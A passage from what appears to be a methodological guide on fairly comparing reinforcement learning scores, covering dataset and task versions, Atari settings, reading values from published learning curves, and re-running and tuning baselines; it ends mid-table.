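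The same appendix also compares FlowQ with DiffusionQL, an older method, but Alles and colleagues state that the DiffusionQL scores come from a third rule. On pen manipulation, FlowQ leads by 64.6 points in the appendix but by only 13.8 in the main table, where they ran both methods under one protocol.

The ranking can also change when a benchmark reports every method's best score instead of its last. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) has separate tables for the two. On the hopper-medium dataset, two of the nine methods had last scores of 63.4 and 64.4 but best scores of 80.0 and 79.6, so their order flips. On halfcheetah-medium, seven of the nine gained no more than 1.2 points from the switch. A reader copying scores from a paper that reports both also needs to check which kind they are copying. *Boosting Continuous Control with Consistency Policy*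 (2023) reports both for its own methods but uses the best scores to compare them with others.

Using test scores to choose which saved model to report distorts a comparison less when the chosen model comes from the same training step for every method. *DyJR* (2026) trains language models on mathematical problems and chooses the saved model with the highest average on the six test benchmarks, without separate validation problems. In the main comparison, that was the model at step 240 for every method and run. The scores may still be slightly high, but no method gained from stopping at a different step.

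### Versions of the data and the task

An offline score depends on the dataset as well as the algorithm. D4RL's locomotion datasets come in versions v0, v1 and v2, and *RAMBO-RL* notes that v2 contains better-performing data than v0. A method trained on v2 therefore tends to have an advantage over a baseline trained on v0.

Researchers have repeatedly compared scores from different versions of the D4RL datasets. The paper introducing Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction, compared the method's scores on v2 with published v0 scores for CQL, an offline baseline. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out this mismatch. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) reports that papers do not always state the version clearly, and that this has caused conflicting results.

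Even a careful paper can mix dataset versions in a way that is hard to notice. Alles and colleagues list v2 datasets for their own AntMaze runs of FlowQ, but copy the scores of IQL, CQL and TD3+BC from the paper that introduced IQL. *RAMBO-RL* reports that paper's IQL scores as AntMaze-v0 results. FlowQ scores 69.3 on AntMaze and IQL 63.0, but the two scores therefore appear to come from different versions. Version labels can also mislead. A footnote in *Design from Policies* explains that the experiments used v1 of one maze dataset because v0 was unavailable, but the text still says v0 for simplicity.

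Papers have handled mismatched dataset versions in several ways. When a method's original paper reports only v0 scores, *RAMBO-RL* takes v2 scores from a later paper that ran the method. *Design from Policies* makes one comparison for each version. *Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that SRPO's scores on AntMaze-v2 had been compared with baseline scores on v0, so it ran SRPO's official code on v0. However, it kept the settings chosen for v2, so SRPO may have been poorly tuned for v0.

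Minari includes another version of D4RL, which Younis and colleagues regenerated with maintained software. The new data is not identical to the old, and some simple methods score higher on the new AntMaze datasets than on the originals, especially in the large mazes. The scale can also change while the task name stays the same. In Minari's separate MuJoCo collection, the expert that defines a score of 100 earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A policy that scores 100 on D4RL's scale for these tasks would score about 75 and 67, respectively, on Minari's.

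*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* uses Minari's data with another scale, on which 1 is the average return of the dataset the agent learned from. An agent that reproduced the weak policy behind HalfCheetah's "simple" dataset would score about 1 on this scale, but under 50 out of 100 on the scale Younis and colleagues use.

The task has its own version, separate from the dataset's. Task names in Gymnasium, the standard library of tasks, end in a version number, such as HalfCheetah-v4 or HalfCheetah-v5. The physics simulator also has versions, and the same policy can produce different movements under each. Younis and colleagues warn that a changed time limit or a missing wrapper (code that modifies the task) is also enough to make scores incomparable. Minari therefore stores the task's settings with each dataset and can rebuild the original environment.

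### Settings of the Atari games

The original Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced sticky actions to prevent this. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With a frame skip of 4, the chance that it never carries out a chosen action is 0.25 to the fourth power, about 0.4%.

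Sticky actions can matter for methods that exploit determinism, but they may matter little for ordinary learning methods. On Asterix, they cut the score of the Brute, a memorising program, from 6,909 to 308. DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, and on Space Invaders it rose from 673 to 687. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) repeated its main experiment with sticky actions and found slightly lower mean scores. It attributes the drop to the learner receiving wrong labels for the actions the emulator had carried out, a side effect of sticky actions.

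Libraries also differ in whether losing a life ends a training episode, and this setting has a larger effect. Castro measured it for DQN but shows the result only as learning curves, with five runs per curve. Ending the episode can help or hurt, depending on the game. It teaches the agent that no reward follows a lost life, which makes the agent more careful. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls the setting essential for reaching DQN's published performance, although the original paper says little about it. *Dopamine* (2018), the paper on the Atari library, reports that ending the episode helps in some simpler games, but cites earlier work in which it hurt in others because the agent could not learn the real consequences of losing a life.

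According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, DQN and Rainbow end training episodes at the first lost life but play the full game in tests. An average score over these training episodes may cover only one life per episode, unless the program adds up the scores from all the lives in a game.

Scores also depend on the available actions and the maximum episode length. Most libraries give the agent only the actions that have an effect in each game (8 instead of all 18 in Phoenix, for example), and Castro shows that this changes DQN's results. Papers cap episodes at different lengths, and without a cap a good agent can collect points for much longer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends a cap of 30 minutes of play, because in games such as Kangaroo an agent can circle forever.

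### A checklist before copying a number

The team should look for each item in the paper's main text, table captions, appendices and footnotes, and then in the released code.

| Question | If the paper and code give no answer |
|---|---|
| Is the score the last test, an average of late tests, or the best? | Treat it as possibly the best, and state that the rule is unknown |
| Did the authors pick the best run, or the best settings for each task? | State that the selection is unknown |
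| Do the episodes come from training or from tests? How many are there, and how random are the actions? | State what is missing, and draw no conclusion from a small difference |
| Which versions of the dataset, task and simulator did the authors use? | Leave the score out of the ranking, or run the baseline again |
| Which returns define 0 and 100? | Use raw returns if the paper gives them; otherwise do not compare |
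| For Atari: sticky actions, lost lives, buttons, time limit? | Name the library and its default settings, and mark them as an assumption |
| How long was the training, and in which unit? | State that the budget is unknown, and do not claim a win at equal training |

The team has all the data for its own runs, so it can score them by the rule the earlier paper used. If that rule is unknown, the team should use its own end-of-training average, never its best score during training, because the baseline score may be a final average. If the baseline score is instead a best-during-training score, the comparison favors the baseline, so a win for the new method is stronger evidence. If the new method loses, the difference in scoring rules may be the reason.

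An unknown task version is more serious because the error could favour either method. When the version is unknown, the team should not print the best score in bold or calculate a percentage improvement.

A short note under the results table can state the uncertainty. For the invented baseline, it might read: "Copied from the original paper (3 million steps, five runs), which does not state whether this is the final or best test score, or which version of the task it used."

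## Estimating a score from a published learning curve

The invented baseline's table gives a score only at 3 million steps, so the team has to take the score at 1 million steps from the learning curve. Digitising a curve means measuring the line's position in the image and converting it to a value on the axis. On a clear plot, a careful reader can usually get within about 2%. Larger errors tend to come from how the curve was drawn, especially from smoothing.

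### Reading the curve step by step

The team should first check whether the figure is a vector graphic, in which lines stay sharp at any zoom. A vector graphic stores each line as a list of coordinates, and a drawing program can show their exact values. If the paper has only an ordinary image, which stores a grid of coloured pixels, the project's web page or the paper's source files may have a larger copy.

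The next step is calibration, which links positions in the image to values on the axes. *Digitize Charts*, the manual for the widely used tool WebPlotDigitizer, describes the usual method, in which the user clicks on two points with known values on each axis, as far apart as possible, and adjusts them at high zoom. Labelled ticks are the safest points to use, because the corner of a plot is not always at zero.

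On a linear axis, suppose that ticks with the values v₁ and v₂ lie at the pixel positions p₁ and p₂. A point at position p then has this value:

value = v₁ + (p − p₁) × (v₂ − v₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the formula becomes:

value = v₁ × (v₂ / v₁)^((p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁))

In the invented plot, the tick for a return of 0 is at pixel row 250 and the tick for 8,000 is at row 50. Image programs count rows from the top, so higher returns have lower row numbers. The tick for 0 steps is at column 60 and the tick for 3 million is at column 360, so each column covers 10,000 steps and 1 million steps is at column 160. The centre of the baseline's curve is at row 135 in that column, so the estimated return is (135 − 250) × 8,000 / (50 − 250) = 4,600.

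Using the wrong formula causes a larger error than marking a point imprecisely. On a logarithmic axis, a point halfway between the ticks for 100 and 10,000 has the value 1,000, but the linear formula would give 5,050.

The reader then finds the edges of the shaded band in the same column. In the example, they are 12 or 13 pixels from the line, which is 480 to 520 points, so the team can only say "roughly 500".

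A second person should repeat the whole procedure, including the calibration, without seeing the first result. If the second reader places the line at row 134, they get 4,640, and a one-pixel difference like this is normal. If the two readings differ by more than two or three pixels, one reader has probably miscalibrated an axis or followed the wrong line.

Finally, the team should read the curve at a point where the paper also prints a number. The table lists 5,800 at 3 million steps, so the line should end at row 105, and in the example it does. The calibration is therefore sound, and the plot and the table probably measure the same thing. If the line had ended at row 112, or 5,520, the seven-pixel gap would be too large to be a reading error. The table might then show each run's best test while the curve shows an average. Raising the 4,600 in proportion would not fix this, because the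 gap between best and average scores can change during training.

### How large the reading error is

The error in a score read from a plot depends on how many points of return each pixel covers. In the example, 8,000 points span 200 pixels, so misreading the height by one pixel changes the score by 40 points. Misreading the horizontal position also matters, because around 1 million steps the baseline's curve rises by 1,500 points per million steps.

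| Slip | Effect on the score read at 1 million steps |
|---|---|
| Line misplaced by one pixel | 40 points |
| Line misplaced by two pixels | 80 points |
| Tick for 8,000 misplaced by one pixel | 23 points |
| Tick for 0 misplaced by one pixel | 17 points |
| Column misplaced by one pixel (10,000 steps) | 15 points |
| Column misplaced by ten pixels (100,000 steps) | 150 points |

Misreading the line by two pixels, and both ticks and the column by one pixel each, gives a combined error of √(80² + 23² + 17² + 15²), or about 86 points. This is less than 2% of 4,600.

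Chance differences between the baseline's runs matter more than the reading error. If the band shows one standard deviation, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 500 / √5, or about 224 points. Adding the reading error raises this to about 240, so measuring the line more precisely would make little difference to the comparison.

The same 40-point reading error matters more near the bottom of the axis, where it is 10% of a score of 400. *A Global Oceanic Dataset of Dissolved Organophosphate Esters* shows this pattern in seawater measurements, comparing WebPlotDigitizer readings of figures with the numbers printed in the same papers. The readings were 94% to 100% of the printed values for large concentrations and 100% to 120% for small ones.

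### Correcting for smoothing

Authors often smooth a learning curve by plotting the average of recent scores instead of each score. While the agent is improving, recent scores are lower than the current one, so the smoothed line runs below the true curve. For a trailing average, which covers only the steps up to the current one:

lag in points ≈ slope × window / 2

Suppose the invented baseline's curve is a trailing average over 200,000 steps, according to its caption. The value plotted at 1 million steps is then the average from 800,000 to 1 million, which is roughly the score at 900,000. The curve rises by 1,500 points per million steps, so this 100,000-step lag makes the plotted value about 150 points too low. The corrected score is about 4,750, which reduces the new method's lead from 600 points to 450.

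The correction also affects the comparison at equal score. The smoothed curve reaches 5,200 at 1.6 million steps, but the unsmoothed one would reach it at about 1.5 million. The new method therefore needs 33% fewer steps to reach that score, rather than 37.5%.

Other kinds of smoothing lag by different amounts. Experiment-tracking software often uses exponential smoothing, in which each plotted value is a weighted average of the previous plotted value and the new score. If the previous value has weight w, the line lags by w / (1 − w) data points. With a weight of 0.9 and one score every 10,000 steps, the lag is 90,000 steps, or 135 points of score in the example. A centred average, which covers equal stretches before and after each step, has almost no lag until the end of the curve, where no later scores exist.

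Some papers plot smoothed curves without describing them as smoothed. For example, a plot of the average return over the last 100 training episodes, with 1,000 steps per episode, shows a trailing average over 100,000 steps. In the example above, this average would be about 75 points too low.

Papers seldom give enough detail to make the correction. Huang and colleagues examined the learning curves in a selection of influential papers and found only one precise description of the smoothing, in *First Return, Then Explore*. They concluded that the PPO paper probably smoothed its curves without mentioning it, and that the Rainbow and TD3 papers mention smoothing but not the method.

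If the smoothing window is known, the team can smooth its own curve the same way instead of estimating the lag. Otherwise, it should state that the baseline's score is probably too low. Unexplained smoothing favours the new method, as does a schedule planned for a longer run.

### Overlapping bands, cut axes and medians

Plots with several methods often have overlapping translucent bands, and the mixed colours can hide an edge of the band the team is measuring. If only one edge is visible and the band shows a standard deviation or standard error, the team can measure from the line to that edge and assume the other side is equal. A band from the lowest to the highest run can be lopsided, so its hidden edge can't be estimated this way. The team can also read the band slightly earlier or later, where it is clear, and report the step they used.

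Crossing lines are a bigger risk than overlapping bands, because the reader may follow the wrong line after they cross. It helps to trace each line back to the matched step from its end, where the methods are usually furthest apart.

Calibrating on two labelled ticks works even if an axis does not start at zero, but an axis with a break in the middle needs a separate calibration for each part. If the plot cuts off the top of a curve, the reader learns only that the score is above the highest value shown, which may still be enough to compare two methods. For example, if the invented plot had ended at 5,500 and the baseline's curve had gone off the top before 1 million steps, the new method's score of 5,200 would have been lower than the baseline's.

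A line may also show the median of the runs instead of the mean. If five runs score 4,900, 4,800, 4,700, 4,600 and 1,500, their median is 4,700, but their mean is 4,100 because one run failed. Readers can't calculate the mean from the median line, but the team can calculate the median of its own ten runs and compare the two medians.

### How accurately people read plots

Most tests of digitising come from medicine and other sciences, where reviewers need numbers that papers show only in figures. The test closest to learning curves is *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* (Turner, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023), which used time-series graphs. Four people read 43 published graphs with WebPlotDigitizer, and the researchers compared the readings with the original data.

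The readers measured heights very accurately but often misjudged horizontal positions. Each reader misread between 9% and 35% of the graphs by at least half a time period. Many of these graphs had tick marks that did not line up with the data. In two cases the tool scaled the axis wrongly because the graph lacked an expected value, such as zero.

These errors hardly affected the study's final estimates, because the statistical model used the order of the points, not their exact times. But misreading the step count on a learning curve can change the score. For example, reading the invented baseline at 1.1 million steps instead of 1 million would add about 150 points.

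One reader took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph. Turner and colleagues think one reader is usually enough, but that several may help when a graph shows a line without separate data points. Most learning curves look like that, so a second reader is worth the few extra minutes. Turner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which six people read 28 plots. Agreement with the original data was above 0.99 for the outcomes and above 0.92 for the standard errors, where 1 is perfect. Values read from a band are therefore likely to be less accurate than values read from the line it surrounds.

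Individual readings can be far off even when the average error is small. *An international dataset on organic molecule concentrations in soil* gives the estimated error for 219 values that its compilers read with WebPlotDigitizer. The mean error was 1.7% and the median 0.85%, but the largest was 16%. On the invented baseline, an error of 1.7% is about 80 points, while one of 16% is more than 700 points, enough to eliminate the new method's lead.

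The choice of tool also matters. Ma, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *LinePilot Digitizer*, tested their own program and three others on 60 artificial line plots:

| Tool | Plots read usably | Average error, counting an unusable plot as 100% |
|---|---|---|
| LinePilot (enhanced) | 93.3% | 8.1% |
| PlotDigitizer Pro | 91.7% | 9.7% |
| WebPlotDigitizer | 86.7% | 16.4% |
| Engauge Digitizer | 23.3% | 79.0% |

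Most of the error comes from failures. Without the unusable plots, the average error is about 1.5% of the plot's range for PlotDigitizer Pro and 3.5% for WebPlotDigitizer. Accuracy was worst for lines one pixel thick and levelled off at three to five pixels. The test used only linear axes, and it scored whole traced curves, which are harder to extract than a single point.

Reading values from a plot with a digitizing tool is slightly more accurate than estimating them by eye. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) cites a study in which two people extracted data from figures in medical trials. Their values agreed with the trials' own data 75% and 73% of the time with the open-source program Plot Digitizer, compared with 66% and 69% by eye. The program also cut the time by 47%.

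### Asking a multimodal model

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can now read many plots without calibration by the user. Polak and Morgan had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the data from a plot, write code to redraw it, and compare the two images (*Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, 2025). On published plots, the vertical error for matched points averaged 2.6% of the range. The main cause of error was the model's tendency to continue a pattern. For example, when the true positions were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, it very often gave 4 instead of 4.1.

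Newer models are more accurate but still imprecise. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for 1,119 values from figures in biology papers whose data were also released. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions and within 2% on 73.8%. For the invented baseline, 2% is 92 points, about the error of a careful human reader. Only 86 of the questions were about line plots, so accuracy on learning curves may differ.

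The models often gave the value of the nearest labelled tick. For a bar that reached 4.99, on an axis whose last label was 4, eight of the 16 models answered 4. A model that rounded the invented baseline's 4,600 up to a tick at 5,000 would cut the new method's apparent lead from 600 points to 200. Logarithmic axes also led to errors. One model read 300 where the true value was about 253, a 19% error that looked small on the plot.

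Models have quickly become better at reading values from plots. *Material Database Agent* (2026) tested several models on one published curve of temperature against pressure, and the average error was about 186 kelvin for Claude Opus 3 but between 1.1 and 3.4 kelvin for four newer models. This was a single plot, though, and *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that advanced models still had trouble getting the numbers right even when their tables were well formed.

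A model can also give a correct number for the wrong line. Carstensen tested nine models on 300 artificial charts, and they scored between 79.1% and 96.0% with a 5% tolerance, but the scoring checked only whether the right numbers appeared, not which series they belonged to. In a plot of five methods, attaching a score to the wrong method would be worse than misreading it slightly. *Pulling values from a graph without an LLM* (Dr. Drang, 2026) describes a similar error. Claude's values for a graph of 29 points differed from careful hand measurements by at most 0.2, on an axis running from about −4 to 5, but it assigned the last seven to the wrong dates.

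Asking a model for one value is better than asking for the whole curve. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, tested five models on dense scatter plots and found that points late in a long answer matched real markers less often than early ones. The models also invented regular grids and placed points in empty regions.

*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports that combining several readings of a chart by the same model improved accuracy by up to 23% in relative terms. A model can therefore serve as the second reader, but a person should still mark the value on the figure and check that it lies on the right line.

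### Dorner's study of published curves

The largest use of digitised curves in reinforcement learning is Dorner's study of sample efficiency, which recorded how many steps or frames each algorithm needed before its published curve first reached a chosen score.

The study covered three groups of tasks. The first was Atari, where Dorner read the median human-normalised score over 57 games for 13 algorithms. Seven of the curves came from the Rainbow paper, which plotted older methods beside its own, and most of the rest came from the papers that introduced the algorithms. The second group was five MuJoCo tasks in which the agent receives the exact state of the simulation, and the third was four DeepMind Control Suite tasks learned from images. For these tasks too, some curves came from later papers that used the algorithm as a baseline.

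Many plots were hard to use, and the study's appendix records what Dorner did about them:

| Problem | Dorner's solution |
|---|---|
| Curve too coarse to show the exact crossing | Interpolated between points |
| Training given in episodes | Multiplied by 1,000 steps, which is too many if episodes ended early |
| Unclear unit, such as "iteration" or "learner step" | Left the paper out |
| Uneven spacing on the horizontal axis | Left the paper out |
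| Plot cut off below the chosen score | Left that score out |
| Too little detail near step zero | Left that score out |
| Line showing the median run (PlaNet) | Used a mean curve from another paper |
| Axis apparently in the wrong unit (SUNRISE on one task) | Assumed thousands of steps, as in the paper's other plots |

The PlaNet case also shows that two papers can report different scores for the same algorithm. On the task Cheetah Run, PlaNet's own paper put the 5% quantile, the level that 95% of results exceed, at around 600. Scores cannot fall below zero, so the mean had to be at least about 570. In a later paper, PlaNet's mean stayed below 524 throughout training, a difference that reading the plots more carefully would not have removed.

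Dorner's Atari curves rarely reached the papers' reported maximum, probably because the reported results came from the best trained agent, while a curve shows typical performance during training. Random errors cannot explain the gap, because they would have put curves above the reported maximum about as often as below it. The gap was second largest for DQN, the oldest algorithm in the comparison, which may have made later progress look faster than it was.

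Taking the first crossing adds another bias. A noisy curve can reach a score by luck well before it stays there, so the method appears to need fewer steps than it does. The hypothetical team should check whether the baseline's curve falls below 5,200 again after 1.6 million steps and, if so, report both the first and last crossings.

Dorner estimated that the number of steps needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari, 5 to 24 months on the state-based tasks and 4 to 9 months on the image-based ones. Small errors in reading a plot have little effect on estimates of changes this large. For example, the early papers on one algorithm may have left 10,000 training steps out of their plots. Adding those steps changed the halving times by at most 0.3 months.

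The estimates were much less stable when they depended on a few curves. When Dorner used the Atari algorithm C51 as the reference, the best result changed only once in three years, and different ways of fitting the trend gave halving times from 1.2 to 42.6 months. The invented team has only one curve and a lead of about 10%, so its estimate is closer to the C51 case than to the broad trend.

### Getting the numbers instead of reading them

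The team should use the original data if it exists. In the PlotGround study, Zhang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 500 questions with either the figures or the tables behind them. The agent came within 5% of the correct answer on 90.0% of the questions with the figures and 97.4% with the tables, and using the tables cost about a quarter as much.

Authors sometimes share their data on request. Turner and colleagues started with 230 time series, found the data for ten in the publications, and got the data for another 50 by writing to the authors. Three series did not match the published graph, so the team should plot any data it receives and compare it with the paper.

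Getting the data from a public archive is often quicker than reading a score from a plot. Open RL Benchmark holds the complete record of each run, including the return at every logged step, and a command-line program selects runs and draws the curves. With these records, the team in our example would avoid the reading error and could choose its own smoothing. It would also have every run's score at 1 million steps, so it could run a proper statistical test.

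For example, Huang and colleagues tested whether a different way of estimating future rewards would change PPO's results. They used existing PPO runs from the archive as the baseline, so they didn't have to train it again. They then changed the original code and started three new runs on each of 15 tasks with the same commands. The modified version did worse on Atari and about equally well on the other tasks.

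Other libraries vary in how much data they share. According to Huang and colleagues, Dopamine publishes the raw test results of each run, and Sample Factory publishes complete logs. Tianshou gives individual runs for Atari but mainly averages for MuJoCo. Spinning Up offers curves without the raw data, and ChainerRL and Acme give only summaries or plots.

Archived runs usually come from a library's version of the algorithm rather than the original code. Before using them, the team should check the settings, the task version and the kind of return logged, and compare the final score with the published one. If an archived run of the invented baseline reached only 5,000 after 3 million steps, its score at 1 million steps would not represent the published method.

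### Labelling a digitised score

A digitised score needs a visible mark in the table itself, because readers often look at the table without the text. The invented team's table could look like this:

| Method | Environment steps | Runs | Average return | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1 million | 10 | 5,200 | own runs |
| Baseline | 1 million | 5 | ≈ 4,750 † | read from a plot |
| Baseline | 3 million | 5 | 5,800 | copied from a table |

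The note for the dagger should give the figure, the readings and any correction: "Two readers measured 4,600 and 4,640 on the published curve. We added 150 points to correct for the curve's trailing average over 200,000 steps. The reading error is about ± 90."

The number of digits should match the precision of the reading. A value read to within 90 points should be rounded to the nearest 50, and an improvement of "9.47%" should become "about 10%". The team should also save the image and the calibration points with its code. Carstensen notes that WebPlotDigitizer can save a record of an extraction, so anyone who doubts the 4,600 estimate can measure the same figure again.

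## Re-running a baseline at the budget of the new method

A re-run gives the hypothetical team a baseline score at 1 million steps under its own protocol, but a bug or careless tuning in the re-run would make the new method look better than it is. The team can catch most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order. It chooses the code, reproduces the published score at the published 3 million steps, changes only the training budget, and then tunes both methods equally. If the score drops unexpectedly, the cause is easier to find because only one thing has changed since the last good result.

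### Reproducing the published score

The best starting point is the baseline's original code, which is usually public. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers by what had been released with them. About 77% came with code, and 13% had none.

If the original code is missing or no longer runs, a well-tested library is the next choice, but its version of the algorithm may differ from the published one. Castro cites a study in which DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its original optimiser, RMSProp, with the newer Adam, so a library's "DQN" may be stronger than the DQN in the 2015 paper. A library's default settings can also be weak. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports results for six offline algorithms with the defaults of d3rlpy, a library for offline reinforcement learning. The interquartile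 mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of all normalised scores, rose from 0.47 with these defaults to 0.93 after tuning.

Writing the baseline from scratch is the last resort. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 papers without their original code and succeeded with 162.

The team then trains the baseline for 3 million steps with the published settings. It should fix the number of runs and their seeds before it sees any score. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026), a project on making machine-learning experiments easier to repeat, set this rule for the people who checked published results for it. It also barred them from adjusting the procedure or repeating valid runs to get closer to the published score. Scores vary by chance, so anyone who keeps trying will eventually get close to the published number, even with a faulty program.

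An honest attempt will not match the published score exactly, so the team needs to decide how close is close enough. Wang and colleagues had five people repeat each experiment and accepted the published score if it lay within this range:

mean of the five results ± 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five results, and 2.776 is the value from Student's t-distribution that makes this a 95% range for one further result. They always extend the range at least 1% of the mean on either side. In the invented example, the published 5,800 is an average of five runs, so the last factor becomes √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.632, if both sets of runs have the same spread.

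If the team's five runs average 5,650 with a standard deviation of 500, the range is 5,650 ± 880, and 5,800 is well inside it. This is only weak evidence that the code is right, because a bug that lowered the baseline's score by 500 points could easily pass the same check. With ten runs, the range would narrow to about ± 620. The team can also compare the two learning curves at several points, since a program with a bug may learn much more slowly and still end near the right score.

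### When the reproduction fails

Wang and colleagues describe a measured score as a sum of three parts:

Y = μ + D + ε

μ is the score that the experiment would give on average if someone carried it out exactly as specified. D is the shift that comes from doing something differently, and ε is chance. More runs average out ε but leave D untouched. If the invented team's five runs had averaged 4,700 instead of 5,650, a few extra runs would be worthwhile to rule out bad luck. After that, the team should look for the difference in procedure.

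A re-run can start by checking the scoring rule, the task version and the unit in which the paper counts steps, and then comparing the settings in the code with those in the paper. Wang and colleagues follow the paper where the two conflict. A paper's main text can also omit settings that its appendix lists. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) adapted Rainbow to Atari 100k to create DER. Its main text describes most of the changes, but only the table of settings in the appendix shows that the learning rate was also raised from 0.0000625 to 0.0001, so someone who worked from the main text alone would train a different agent.

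Checking the program in parts is much faster than waiting for a complete run. For example, the team can measure the return of a random policy and compare the score after 100,000 steps with the published curve. Salunkhe and colleagues tested AI agents on reproducing papers. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average.

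If the team still cannot reproduce the published score, it can try a second implementation or write to the authors. Such failures are common. Wang and colleagues selected 1,463 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers, all with official code. Five people working separately could not confirm about 30% of them: 12.5% ran but gave an incompatible number, 12.7% were blocked by missing files or defects, and 4.4% needed restricted access or too much computing power.

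A team that cannot reproduce the published score should report its own number beside it and list what it tried. It should not claim a win based only on the low re-run. A baseline that falls 1,100 points short of the published score at 3 million steps is probably also too weak at 1 million. A safer comparison is to train the new method for 3 million steps and compare its score with the published 5,800.

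### Changing the budget, then tuning both methods

Once the code reproduces the published score, the team reduces the training to 1 million steps and keeps everything else the same, except for schedules that span the whole run, which have to shrink too. For example, Rainbow corrects for the way it samples old experience, and this correction rises from 0.4 to 1 over the run. Van Hasselt and colleagues shortened that rise from 50 million steps to 100,000.

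The baseline still uses its published settings for 3 million steps, which may not suit a run of 1 million. Both methods therefore need tuning at 1 million steps, with the same number of trials and the same search method. The final test should use seeds, and if possible tasks, that were not used for tuning.

Separate seeds matter because the best score from many trials is partly luck. Suppose the team tries 25 equally good configurations with one run each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 600. The highest score will on average be about 1,180 points above the true mean. Training the chosen configuration again with new seeds removes this bias.

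Giving one method more trials than another can make it appear better when it isn't. Suppose two identical methods get 50 trials and five trials, and the team reports the best trial of each. The first will gain about 1,350 points from luck and the second about 700, so the first will appear to lead by 650, more than the 600 points by which the new method beat the baseline on the plot. Testing the chosen configurations on new seeds would also remove this false lead, but configurations differ in quality, and 50 trials are more likely than five to find a good one. The number of trials should therefore be equal even if the team uses new seeds for the final test.

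The largest study of equal tuning is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. It used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, usually with 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset. It also ran the original code of several algorithms with the settings their developers recommended, or with those for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs covered, the tuned versions scored substantially higher and the ranking of the algorithms changed. For example, IQL was behind BCQ with the recommended settings and ahead of it after tuning.

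The best of 200 trials unsurprisingly beat the published configuration, which is a single attempt. The change in ranking matters more for comparing methods, because a table built from published settings would have ranked the wrong method first. The tuned scores are averages over the best quarter of trials, which could include lucky runs, so the researchers retrained chosen configurations with five seeds each. The overall scores were nearly identical.

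The choice of settings affected scores more than the choice of seed in 92% of 731 algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83% when outlying configurations were excluded. Running more seeds therefore gives a more precise estimate of a badly tuned baseline's score but doesn't correct for the poor tuning. Among the best quarter of configurations, settings and seeds affected scores about equally, so further tuning gains little once a search has reached that group.

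The researchers recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. In simulated control tasks, most of the improvement in score came within that many trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after that. A search long enough to find a good policy may therefore be too short to show which of two methods with similar scores is better.

Giving both methods 25 trials achieves little if the search leaves out the settings that matter for the baseline. In the simulated control tasks, the most influential setting for BCQ was the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and for Decision Transformer it was the size of the network. A team that tuned only the learning rate would have helped one method much more than the other, even with equal trials. The team should also check whether the best trials lie at the edge of the search range, which would mean the range was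 too narrow.

Teams that cannot do any tuning can reuse results from tuning on other environments. The same researchers took the best 10% of trials from other environments and used the median value of each setting as a new default. On 25 environments not used in the calculation, this raised the IQM from 0.47 with d3rlpy's defaults to 0.70, about half of the gain from full tuning.

In the invented example, the team tried 25 configurations of its own method, so it also tries 25 configurations of the baseline. It reruns the best one and the published settings with new seeds, finds that the best one does no better, and keeps the published settings. It then runs the baseline ten more times for 1 million steps each, again with new seeds, and gets an average score of 4,850 with a standard deviation of 700.

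### SimPLe and Rainbow on Atari

The best-known dispute over a re-run baseline concerns learning Atari games from 100,000 steps. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe and compared it with Rainbow, which learns directly from stored experience. SimPLe learns to predict a game's next image and reward, then trains its policy almost entirely inside this simulated version of the game.

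Researchers had not generally tested older methods with so little training, so Kaiser and colleagues ran Rainbow themselves. They spent considerable time tuning it instead of keeping the settings meant for 200 million frames, but they tuned it for 1 million steps, ten times the length of the comparison. Their method, SimPLe, learned faster on almost all of the 26 games, and Rainbow needed more than ten times as many steps to reach the same score on Freeway.

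Two groups suspected that the difference came from the number of gradient updates. With its standard settings, Rainbow starts learning after 20,000 steps and then makes one update every four steps, so it makes only 20,000 updates in 100,000 steps. SimPLe, by contrast, trained its policy on 15.2 million simulated steps.

Van Hasselt and colleagues let their version, DER, start after 1,600 steps and update at every step. They also changed the learning targets to look 20 steps ahead instead of 3, and used a smaller network. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency in Deep Reinforcement*, went further, with eight updates per step. The table compares the versions after 100,000 steps:

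| Method | Updates per step | Updates in total | Median score, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|
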